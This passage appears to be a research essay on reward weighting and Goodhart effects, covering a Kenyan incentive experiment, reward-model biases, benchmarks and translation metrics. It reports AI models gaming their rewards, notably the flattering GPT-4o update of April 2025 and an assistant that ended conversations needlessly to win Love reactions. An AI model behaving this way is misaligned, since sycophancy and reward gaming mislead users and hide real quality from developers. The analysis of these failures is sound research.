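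The researchers gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to a predicted trait instead. The eight traits included income, marital status, technical skill and intelligence (whether a person scored above the median on a non-verbal test). One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner".

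The researchers fitted the standard rule for each trait using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weights and drops weak criteria. The data were people's recorded traits and their phone use in weeks without incentives. Each behaviour is a criterion with a weight fitted to the outcome, which here is the trait rather than success. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen. The rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent.

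Each week, the researchers randomly chose each participant's trait, whether the rule was standard or robust, and whether it was hidden or disclosed. If the rule was hidden, participants saw only the trait and the maximum reward. If it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn.

### Measuring what it costs to change a behaviour

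The researchers built the robust rule in five steps:

1. Record each person's natural behaviour in weeks without incentives.
2. In other weeks, offer payments of random size for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call.
3. Estimate from the responses how costly each behaviour is to change and how much people differ in gaming ability.
4. Use these estimates to predict how people would respond to any set of weights.
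5. Choose the weights that predict the trait most accurately after that response.

Step 4 assumes quadratic costs, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. A change of d costs a person cd²/(2γ), where γ is gaming ability, so if each unit earns w, the person stops at

d = γw / c

Gaming then raises the score by w × d, or γw²/c, so halving a weight cuts this increase to a quarter.

The table shows some of the estimated costs and the weekly change they imply for a person with a gaming ability of 1 who earns one cent per unit.

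| Behaviour | Cost (c) | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people outside the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Complex measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. The estimated cost of changing average call length by one second runs into the millions, which probably means only that the payments had no measurable effect on it. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, but people who reported advanced technical skills had an advantage of only 9%.

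The individual cost estimates are less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers paid people to send texts, they sent 24.5 more texts for each cent of incentive, with a standard error of 16.1. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same effect as highly significant. The 2025 standard errors account for several observations coming from the same person. A joint test still firmly rejects the hypothesis that payments changed none of the behaviours.

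### A cheap behaviour and a costly one

One of the paper's simulations has two unrelated behaviours, each with a variance of 1. The trait equals 1.4 times the first behaviour plus the second, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The first behaviour predicts the trait better but is also easier to change, with a difficulty of 4 compared with 32 for the second. Half of the simulated people have a gaming ability of 1 and the other half have 10, regardless of their trait.

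Without gaming, the best weights are 1.4 and 1. If the evaluator uses them, the formula above implies that gaming adds 0.5 points to the scores of the first group and 5.2 to those of the second. The behaviour that is easier to game causes 94% of this difference. The evaluator can subtract the average increase, but because they don't know who belongs to which group, the expected squared error still rises from 0.25 to 5.75. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of only 3.21.

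Once people game the rule, the best weights are about 0.63 for the behaviour that is easier to change and 0.87 for the harder one, with an error of 1.17. The easier behaviour has lost more than half its weight and the harder one 13%, so the harder one now has the larger weight. A LASSO penalty also reduces the error, because people have less reason to game smaller weights, but only to about 1.5 at best. It takes the same amount off both weights, so the easier behaviour keeps the larger one.

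The income rule in Kenya changed in a similar way. Its weight on texts sent went from −0.395 to −0.107, while its weight on calls made fell only from 0.625 to 0.542. The new rule no longer used texts received. Part of the lost weight moved to evening texts, which were slightly harder to change.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers measured the gap between the payment each person earned and the payment their true trait warranted. The table gives the root mean squared error across all traits, with standard errors in brackets.

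| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
| Robust | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rule's error by 11%. Switching from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust rule increased error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The 2020 version had the same 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the switch.

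The robust rule was more accurate by $0.51 (p = 0.021) when both rules were disclosed, but by only $0.07 (p = 0.089) when both were hidden. This fits the explanation that the benefit comes from anticipating gaming, because people could hardly game a rule they did not know. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rule was disclosed, compared with 39% when it was hidden.

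The evidence is weaker for single traits. For income, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure was $0.19, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Neither rule was much use for predicting income, since phone use explained less than 3% of its variation. Paying everyone the average would have increased the error by only about 1%. Phone use predicted some of the other traits far better, including a measure of overall phone activity, so those traits probably contributed more to the pooled result.

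The choice of traits also favoured the robust rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they preferred traits for which the two rules differed clearly, a criterion missing from their registered plan. They acknowledge that these traits may be unusually sensitive to gaming.

Another check in the appendix leaves out people whom the researchers had earlier paid to change a behaviour included in the rule. When the rules are disclosed, the robust rule still has a smaller error than the standard one, $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule's error is now larger when it is hidden ($5.12, with a standard error of 0.45) than when it is disclosed, so this check does not reproduce the 23% increase in error from disclosure.

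### How precisely an evaluator needs to know the costs

The cost model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, even when it predicts the amount of gaming inaccurately. If so, rough cost estimates might be good enough.

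Their simulations support this for income. When the rules are disclosed, the predicted error is $3.88 with standard weights and $3.59 with robust ones. Discarding the half of the behaviours that cost least to change and fitting ordinary weights to the rest gives an error of $3.60, which is almost the whole improvement. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. These guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, yet weights based on them give an error of $3.64. For intelligence, neither shortcut improves on standard weights, but even the full method reduces the error by only about a cent.

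### Refitting the rule instead

Companies more often keep a rule secret and refit it periodically. Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting with three behaviours. The first was both the best predictor and the easiest to change. Everyone in the simulation knows each new rule and adapts fully, so the results apply to refitting once the rule is no longer secret. The next table shows the squared error after people have responded to each rule. The last column, from the online appendix, uses pooled data from all previous rounds.

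| Fit | Latest round only | All rounds so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4,198 | 4,198 |
| 2nd | 1,491 | 1,491 |
| 3rd | 4,215 | 10.1 |
| 4th | 1,488 | 8.6 |
| 1,001st | 8,401 | 7.2 |
| 1,002nd | 1,101 | 7.2 |

Refitting to the latest round never settles, for the same reason as in the two-criterion model described earlier. Each new rule has a squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it, so an evaluator who looked only at past data would not notice the problem. Pooling the data stops the alternation. The robust rule's error is 6.9, slightly lower than pooling ever achieves. In the extreme case the researchers chose, though, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 10, so the robust rule is only about 30% better than that.

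In a similar simulation from the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues found that refitting to pooled data needed over a thousand announced rules to approach the robust rule's accuracy. Most of the improvement came much sooner, with the error falling from 3,961 to 8.4 by the third rule and to 2.1 after a hundred refits, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule. The main drawback of refitting in this case is therefore the damage the first two rules do.

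The researchers also simulated refitting with the costs they had measured in Kenya, using only the latest data each time. After about four rounds, accuracy came close to that of the robust rule, and a developer who stopped checking then would have concluded that refitting worked. Accuracy then declined, though only slightly for income. For intelligence, the rule ended up less accurate than it had been before any refitting.

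### From phone users to trained models

Measuring costs takes time and money. The researchers spent most of the first 19 weeks enrolling people and paying them to change single behaviours, and obtained costs for 64 of the more than 1,000 features. Large mistakes in the cost estimates can also matter. In a 2020 simulation, the researchers assumed costs twice as high as the true ones and ignored links between behaviours. The error was 10.8, which was far lower than with standard weights but slightly higher than from predicting the average. Two rounds of refitting reduced it to 2.5.

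The model also leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a student who "games" a test by studying and so learns the subject. In Kenya, the researchers had recorded the traits beforehand, and nobody became richer by making more calls that week, so they could treat every change in behaviour as gaming. A developer cannot assume that every change in behaviour under a rubric is gaming. A method that reduces the weight on citations because citing is easy would also discourage a model from looking for sources.

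The Kenyan participants could weigh the effort and expense of each change against the payment, and could stop sending extra texts as soon as the payments ended. A language model in training makes no such comparison and may keep a habit that is no longer rewarded, so a developer would have to measure how hard each criterion is to game in a different way. The developer could imitate the second step of the Kenyan method by rewarding one criterion at a time in short training runs and recording how fast each score rises. The Kenyan results don't show whether these measurements would hold in a longer run, in which the model has time to discover new ways to game the criteria.

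## What approval data and deployed assistants show

Björkegren and colleagues recorded people's traits before anyone had a reason to game the rules, so they knew what the weights ought to predict. Developers of AI assistants seldom have such a record, but they have plenty of approval data, such as which of two answers a rater preferred or whether a user clicked thumbs-up. Regressions on these data give some idea of which properties a weight fitted to approval would reward. OpenAI has also described what happened when it gave user feedback more influence over a deployed model.

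### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated how much agreement adds to an answer's chance of approval. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 properties, then used logistic regression to relate these comparisons to raters' choices. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of raters' preferences from the AI company Anthropic.

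The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model Anthropic had trained on the same data. Each of the strongest properties raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to only about 56%, though three such properties together would raise it to 67%.

Agreement with the user's beliefs ranked first, partly because Sharma and colleagues combined the effects of matching stated and implied beliefs, which overlapped too much to separate, but counted the other properties individually. In other versions of the analysis, agreement stayed near the top but did not always come first. Truthfulness also had a positive weight, so the data favoured both truth and agreement with the user, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

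The researchers then tested how optimising for approval affects a model's behaviour. They used the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. This preference model was trained partly on the same data. They measured whether a model praised a text more when the user said they liked it, changed a factual answer to match the user's guess, or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

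When the preference model picked the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, stronger selection reduced the second kind of sycophancy and the third, repeating the user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model, the first and third kinds increased. A positive weight on agreement is one of many influences on sycophancy, and its effect depends on the starting model and the optimisation method.

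The preference model could still have done better, since it picked less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation it scored. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. The brief corrections were along the lines of "that doesn't seem right to me", so some of this may be a reasonable preference for an explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

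These models are now several generations old, and newer evidence complicates the link between approval data and sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's opinions, and how readily it validated the user in questions about personal life.

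Before preference training, models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Three of the four increases involved OLMo 3. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions, came from a stage in which OLMo 3 trained on tasks with checkable answers.

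Even so, in the preference data for all three models, the chosen responses scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activations. The example answers may also have passed on effects of approval, because many were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence, and that larger models may behave differently.

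### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied a property that is much easier to change. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, drawn from human raters of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and a language model prompted to write better and worse replies (RLCD).

To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the reward before and after training within each band. An increase within a band cannot come from longer answers. Any remaining increase in overall reward comes from answers shifting into longer bands.

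| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the original model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

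The 2% for WebGPT is the most striking figure but one of the least reliable, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both models. A second run kept the model closer to its starting point, so the answer lengths overlapped more, and the share rose to 15%, with length still accounting for most of the gain.

The first two rows help explain how this happened. Raters preferred the longer of two WebGPT answers only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model learned a much stronger preference for length. If length and reward were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 would make it prefer the longer answer about 76% of the time. A model trained to predict choices will rely on a weak predictor if it finds little else to use, and this reward model was right on only 61.5% of pairs. Training then favors whatever raises the reward, however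 weak the raters' original preference was.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Models trained this way did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. However, the answers were judged by language models imitating human annotators, and the researchers warn that these judges may themselves favour longer answers.

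### Different raters, different weights

Sharma and Singhal and their colleagues decided in advance which properties to examine. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the properties from the data. They represented the difference between the two answers in each pair as a vector and trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. This network describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set, here about four of 32 in a typical pair. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and named the feature, and the researchers kept only names that were also accurate on other pairs.

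A logistic regression then related each feature to the raters' choices, controlling for the difference in length. The features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results concern taste and judgement.

The table gives some of the associations they found. Each figure is the average change, in percentage points, in an answer's predicted chance of winning.

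| Source of preferences | Property of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
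| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Voters on LMArena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers, marked down refusals, while the HH-RLHF raters marked down answers that went along with dangerous requests. To test whether differing feature definitions caused such conflicts, the researchers had a language model apply the same definitions to 10,000 pairs from each of five collections. Some associations still changed sign. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about values.

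A developer who fits one set of weights to a mixture of these collections gets a compromise that may suit none of the groups. The weights also depend on the proportions of the mixture, so if those differ at the next re-estimation, sampling alone will cause metric drift, without any gaming.

The estimated weights also depend on how the answers were produced, because a regression cannot estimate a weight for a property on which the answers never differ. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and those answers often differed in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with different values, so its answers differed more in content.

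In many LMArena pairs, one answer correctly refused a harmful request, the other complied, and voters preferred the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest form of this pattern and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and did not change detectably on other questions.

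The original reward model did far worse than chance on the safety questions, so it had thoroughly learned the voters' dislike of refusals. The corrected model still got more than half of them wrong, and the researchers did not train an assistant on either. The swap replaced the voters' verdict with the researchers' judgement of what ought to count. It did not fix a recording error, since the voters really had chosen those answers. The researchers' judgement is easy to defend for toxic content, but by applying it they put importance weights back into a system fitted to outcomes.

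### What preference training adds to a reward model

A regression on the finished reward model cannot show which of its scoring tendencies came from a particular preference dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing two versions of a small open reward model. The earlier version was trained on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF.

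GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were targets, the properties that the preference data were meant to teach, namely helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might pick up by accident. For each version, the researchers fitted

reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

where each f is a yes-or-no feature and each β its weight, as in the regression on chemistry marks. Here each pair also has its own α, so the regression compares answers to the same prompt. These weights describe a reward model's scores, not the raters' choices directly.

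The coefficient for harmlessness went from −0.85 to 2.09, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two versions' scores cover similar ranges, roughly 14 and 15 points, so the coefficients are comparable. This suggests that training on the preference data strengthened an intended preference, for harmlessness, and weakened an unintended one, for eloquence, although eloquence still raised scores. Superficial properties do not always gain weight in preference training.

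The later version of the reward model agreed with the raters on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Both versions disagreed with the raters on 18% of pairs, and the later version disagreed on another 8% where the earlier one had agreed. Revel and colleagues suspect that some of the raters' labels are wrong, because GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions had agreed with them, but on only 34% of those where both had disagreed. This is some evidence of labeling errors, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may also make the same mistakes about what is helpful.

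### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

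OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a more detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

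To see how harmless changes can add up in this way, suppose that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on each of two new signals. The table gives the flattering answer's overall advantage.

| Weights | Advantage of flattery |
|---|---|
| Main signal only | −0.30 |
| Main signal 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Main signal 0.6, two new signals 0.2 each | +0.02 |

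A developer who tested each new signal separately would find that training still discouraged flattery, even though the two together encourage it. OpenAI did not give its actual weights in either account or report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery.

Offline evaluations before release looked good, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the experts' concerns.

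That trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI says such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are much the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward, so the trial could not serve as a gold score. Refitting the weights would have the same problem. If flattery raises approval and the developer records approval as success, new data will keep supporting the weight on flattery however far the behaviour spreads. Refitting corrected the weights in the two-criterion model because the developer there eventually observed true quality.

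In the first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training to reduce sycophancy, and let users choose between personalities. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, invite volunteers to try models early, and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Flattery can raise long-term satisfaction less easily than it can win an immediate click, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to observe, which slows any re-estimation based on it.

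### Rewarding reactions in a live product

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a more controlled test of the same idea. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a "Love" reaction. They then trained one version of an assistant with a moderate weight on this prediction and another with a large weight, and compared both with a baseline in a live product.

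Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the large one. The increase was greatest in emotional conversations, such as role-play, companionship and relationship advice. The model with the large weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because users tend to give a warm goodbye a Love reaction.

Since the versions ran side by side, the comparison is good evidence that raising the weight caused more reactions. Neither of OpenAI's accounts can establish the same for thumbs-up clicks. The 28% gain is in reactions, which the reward was built to predict, so it doesn't measure whether the conversations did people more good. The needless endings suggest that part of the gain came from gaming the reward. The researchers found these endings by reading responses, much as OpenAI's expert testers had noticed a problem that did not show up in the numbers.

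### When approval is a good guide

Each regression describes associations in one group of people choosing between one set of answers, which can be misleading. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A rubric that copied this weight would penalise environmental information even when a user asked for it.

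An association also doesn't show that adding a property would win approval. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of every eight WebGPT answers they sampled, the average length rose from 100 to 141 tokens, but the longer answers won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary ones. Training a model with length as the reward produced answers that averaged just 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers guess that training had to keep the model close to its original style, which prevented padding and led it to write more descriptive answers. If so, a crude reward for length improved something that raters valued.

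Revel and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause within the reward model by rewriting texts in a more positive tone and scoring them again. The rewriting made the model's scores more likely to disagree with those of the human raters. A developer could test approval the same way, by showing people versions of an answer that differ only in tone or only in length.

A property that causes approval may still be worth rewarding, because users often want it for good reasons. A detailed answer usually takes more words, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length may reflect information. Movva and colleagues compared their features with the explanations raters wrote for their choices. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Many of the associations therefore match reasons that raters themselves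 give, such as wanting a direct answer with specific details.

The weight on length seems more justified for some tasks than for others. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the preference data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. On technical questions, the model trained on the new reward wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time. On the RLCD conversations, rebalancing made the answers slightly shorter, and the raters preferred them only 44% of the time. On WebGPT, the rebalanced reward model predicted choices barely better than chance, so it provided little useful training signal.

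Removing the influence of length can therefore also remove some of the quality, and leaderboards that adjust their rankings for length and style have the same problem. People also differ in what they want. Community Alignment's raters preferred lists to paragraphs by a wide margin on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A weight on lists that matches the average preference lowers the scores of the answers that the raters who prefer paragraphs like best.

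## What benchmarks and leaderboards show

Benchmark makers rarely find out whether an answer helped its user, so they tie their scores to success indirectly, through visitors' votes, expert ratings, or agreement among many tests. When developers aim for the score, the effect depends partly on which of these measures the maker used.

### Choosing prompts that separate models

LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model. This is the logistic formula that Go and colleagues fitted to pairs of answers, except that d is now model A's strength minus model B's. A lead of 100 points on the site's published scale means winning 64% of the votes.

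Votes take time and money to collect, so Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts on which a judge replaces the voters. Their program, BenchBuilder, picks the prompts in four steps:

1. Take 200,000 prompts that visitors sent to Arena, remove duplicates, long conversations and languages other than English, and sort the rest into 4,000 topics.
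2. Have GPT-4-Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt has, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge.
3. Discard prompts with fewer than six of the qualities, and topics that average fewer than five.
4. Draw two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

The judge then compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4.

Li and colleagues assess a benchmark on two main measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement with Arena scores a pair +1 if both rankings put the two models in the same order with confidence, −1 if they put them in opposite orders with confidence, and 0 if the order is uncertain in either ranking. The table covers 20 models.

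| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Arena | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench, an older set of prompts, has almost the same rank correlation as the others but separates few models with confidence. The paper defines agreement as an average over all pairs of models, but the reported figures cannot have been calculated that way, because some exceed separability, which such an average could never do. They probably leave out pairs that Arena cannot separate.

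A language model's judgement selects the prompts, much as it might set importance weights. The votes are used only after the four steps, as a check, but they can still influence the design through the choice of judge. On the same prompts, agreement with Arena was 91% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 66% with Llama 3 70B, so a developer who picks the judge with the best agreement is fitting the benchmark to Arena's voters.

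Li and colleagues also ran BenchBuilder on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The random prompts still separated 76% of model pairs, against 87% for the selected ones, but their agreement with Arena was much lower (36% against 89%), as was their rank correlation (0.46 against 0.92). A set of prompts can therefore separate models well and still rank them differently from Arena's voters.

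### Weighting tests by how well they discriminate

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, the exam method that Yazdani and colleagues applied to criteria, but treats a whole benchmark as the exam question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = a(C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The fitting procedure estimates all of these numbers together so that the expected scores match the observed ones.

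The slope acts as a discrimination weight. In the simplest case, where each test has only a pass or a fail and its slope and difficulty are known, the best estimate of C depends on the results only through

a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ

where r₁ is 1 if the model passed test 1 and 0 if it failed. A test with a slope of 2 therefore counts four times as much as one with a slope of 0.5.

For scores between 0 and 1, the effect of a gain in ability also depends on where the model starts on the curve. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability rises from the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it improves from 50% to 73%. A rise from four units above to five improves the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so a benchmark that has become easy does little to distinguish the strongest models.

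The index fits benchmarks to one another, with no outside measure of success. A benchmark gets a steep slope if its scores rise sharply as models improve on the other benchmarks, so a test of something unrelated gets a shallow slope even if it is useful. This method partly protects against a developer training for a single benchmark, because the other results hold the estimate down. But if training on exam-style questions raises scores on twenty benchmarks at once, there is no such protection, because the index counts the whole rise as capability.

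### Choosing translation metrics by human ratings

Machine translation has the longest record of scores that researchers chose for their agreement with human ratings and then optimised. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the yearly comparisons of translation metrics back to 2007. They now take place at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people rate the output of translation systems and the organisers check which automatic metrics agree with the ratings.

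To compare metrics at the level of whole systems, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy, the average over all pairs of systems of

1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

where pₕ is the p-value from a test of whether people prefer the first system to the second, and pₘ is the p-value from the same test on the metric's scores. If the ratings give 0.02 and the metric 0.30, the pair contributes 0.72. A metric thus gets most credit when it ranks two systems as people do and with similar confidence.

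Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Many newer ones are neural networks trained on past ratings. COMET-22, for example, learned mainly from WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. The weights in these networks are fitted to an outcome, the rater's score, but they don't correspond to a list of criteria. Developers add a second round of fitting when they adopt the metrics that agreed best with the latest WMT ratings.

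The metrics soon became targets. According to Gehrmann, researchers used word-overlap metrics as rewards in the 2010s and got clumsy text with high scores. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem, which led researchers to regularly use evaluation metrics in training. BLEURT appeared in 2020 and was included in WMT's comparison of metrics that year. By 2021, researchers were testing it as a reward.

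### When a metric picks the translation

A metric can also select translations without any training. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a form of best-of-n selection, a model generates many translations of one sentence. A program scores each translation using the others as references and keeps the one with the best average score.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used different metrics to choose among them. They compared the chosen translations with those from greedy decoding, which selects the most probable next token at each step. The table gives average scores over 14 language pairs.

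| Translation chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the translations selected with it. Translations selected with MetricX also scored well above greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL, and vice versa. Both metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. A developer who selected with one and evaluated with the other would conclude that quality had risen.

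Human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their markings, selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX on Chinese to English.

The types of error help explain why. In Chinese user reviews translated into English, selection with MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one example, a seller says an item has not gone out yet and will ship that afternoon. Both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL gave top scores to a translation saying the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

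Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected in this way. Kovacs and colleagues suspect those gains came from fluency, which current models already have without selection. If so, the metric was a good guide for older systems and became a worse one partly because translation improved. A weight fitted to outcomes can stop being useful in the same way once every response meets the criterion that used to distinguish the good ones.

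Averaging the ranks from several metrics worked better. The best combination beat greedy decoding significantly across the six language pairs, probably because the metrics make different mistakes. The study used one translation model and only one rater per passage, and the results varied by type of text. From English to German, MetricX did slightly better than greedy decoding on reviews, social media and speech, but much worse on news.

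At WMT in 2024, Tower-v2-MBR, which used COMET to choose its translations, came first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) describe this result in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and call the problem metric interference.

Their own experiments suggest that how a developer uses the metric matters. When they used the metric CometKiwi to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, the trained model improved on all nine metrics they checked for English to Chinese, including simple word overlap. When they used COMET to pick from 20 finished translations, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Without interference, a gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time.

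COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for most sentences, but for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. A developer could therefore read a sample of the translations, find most of them fine, and miss the cases that inflated the average.

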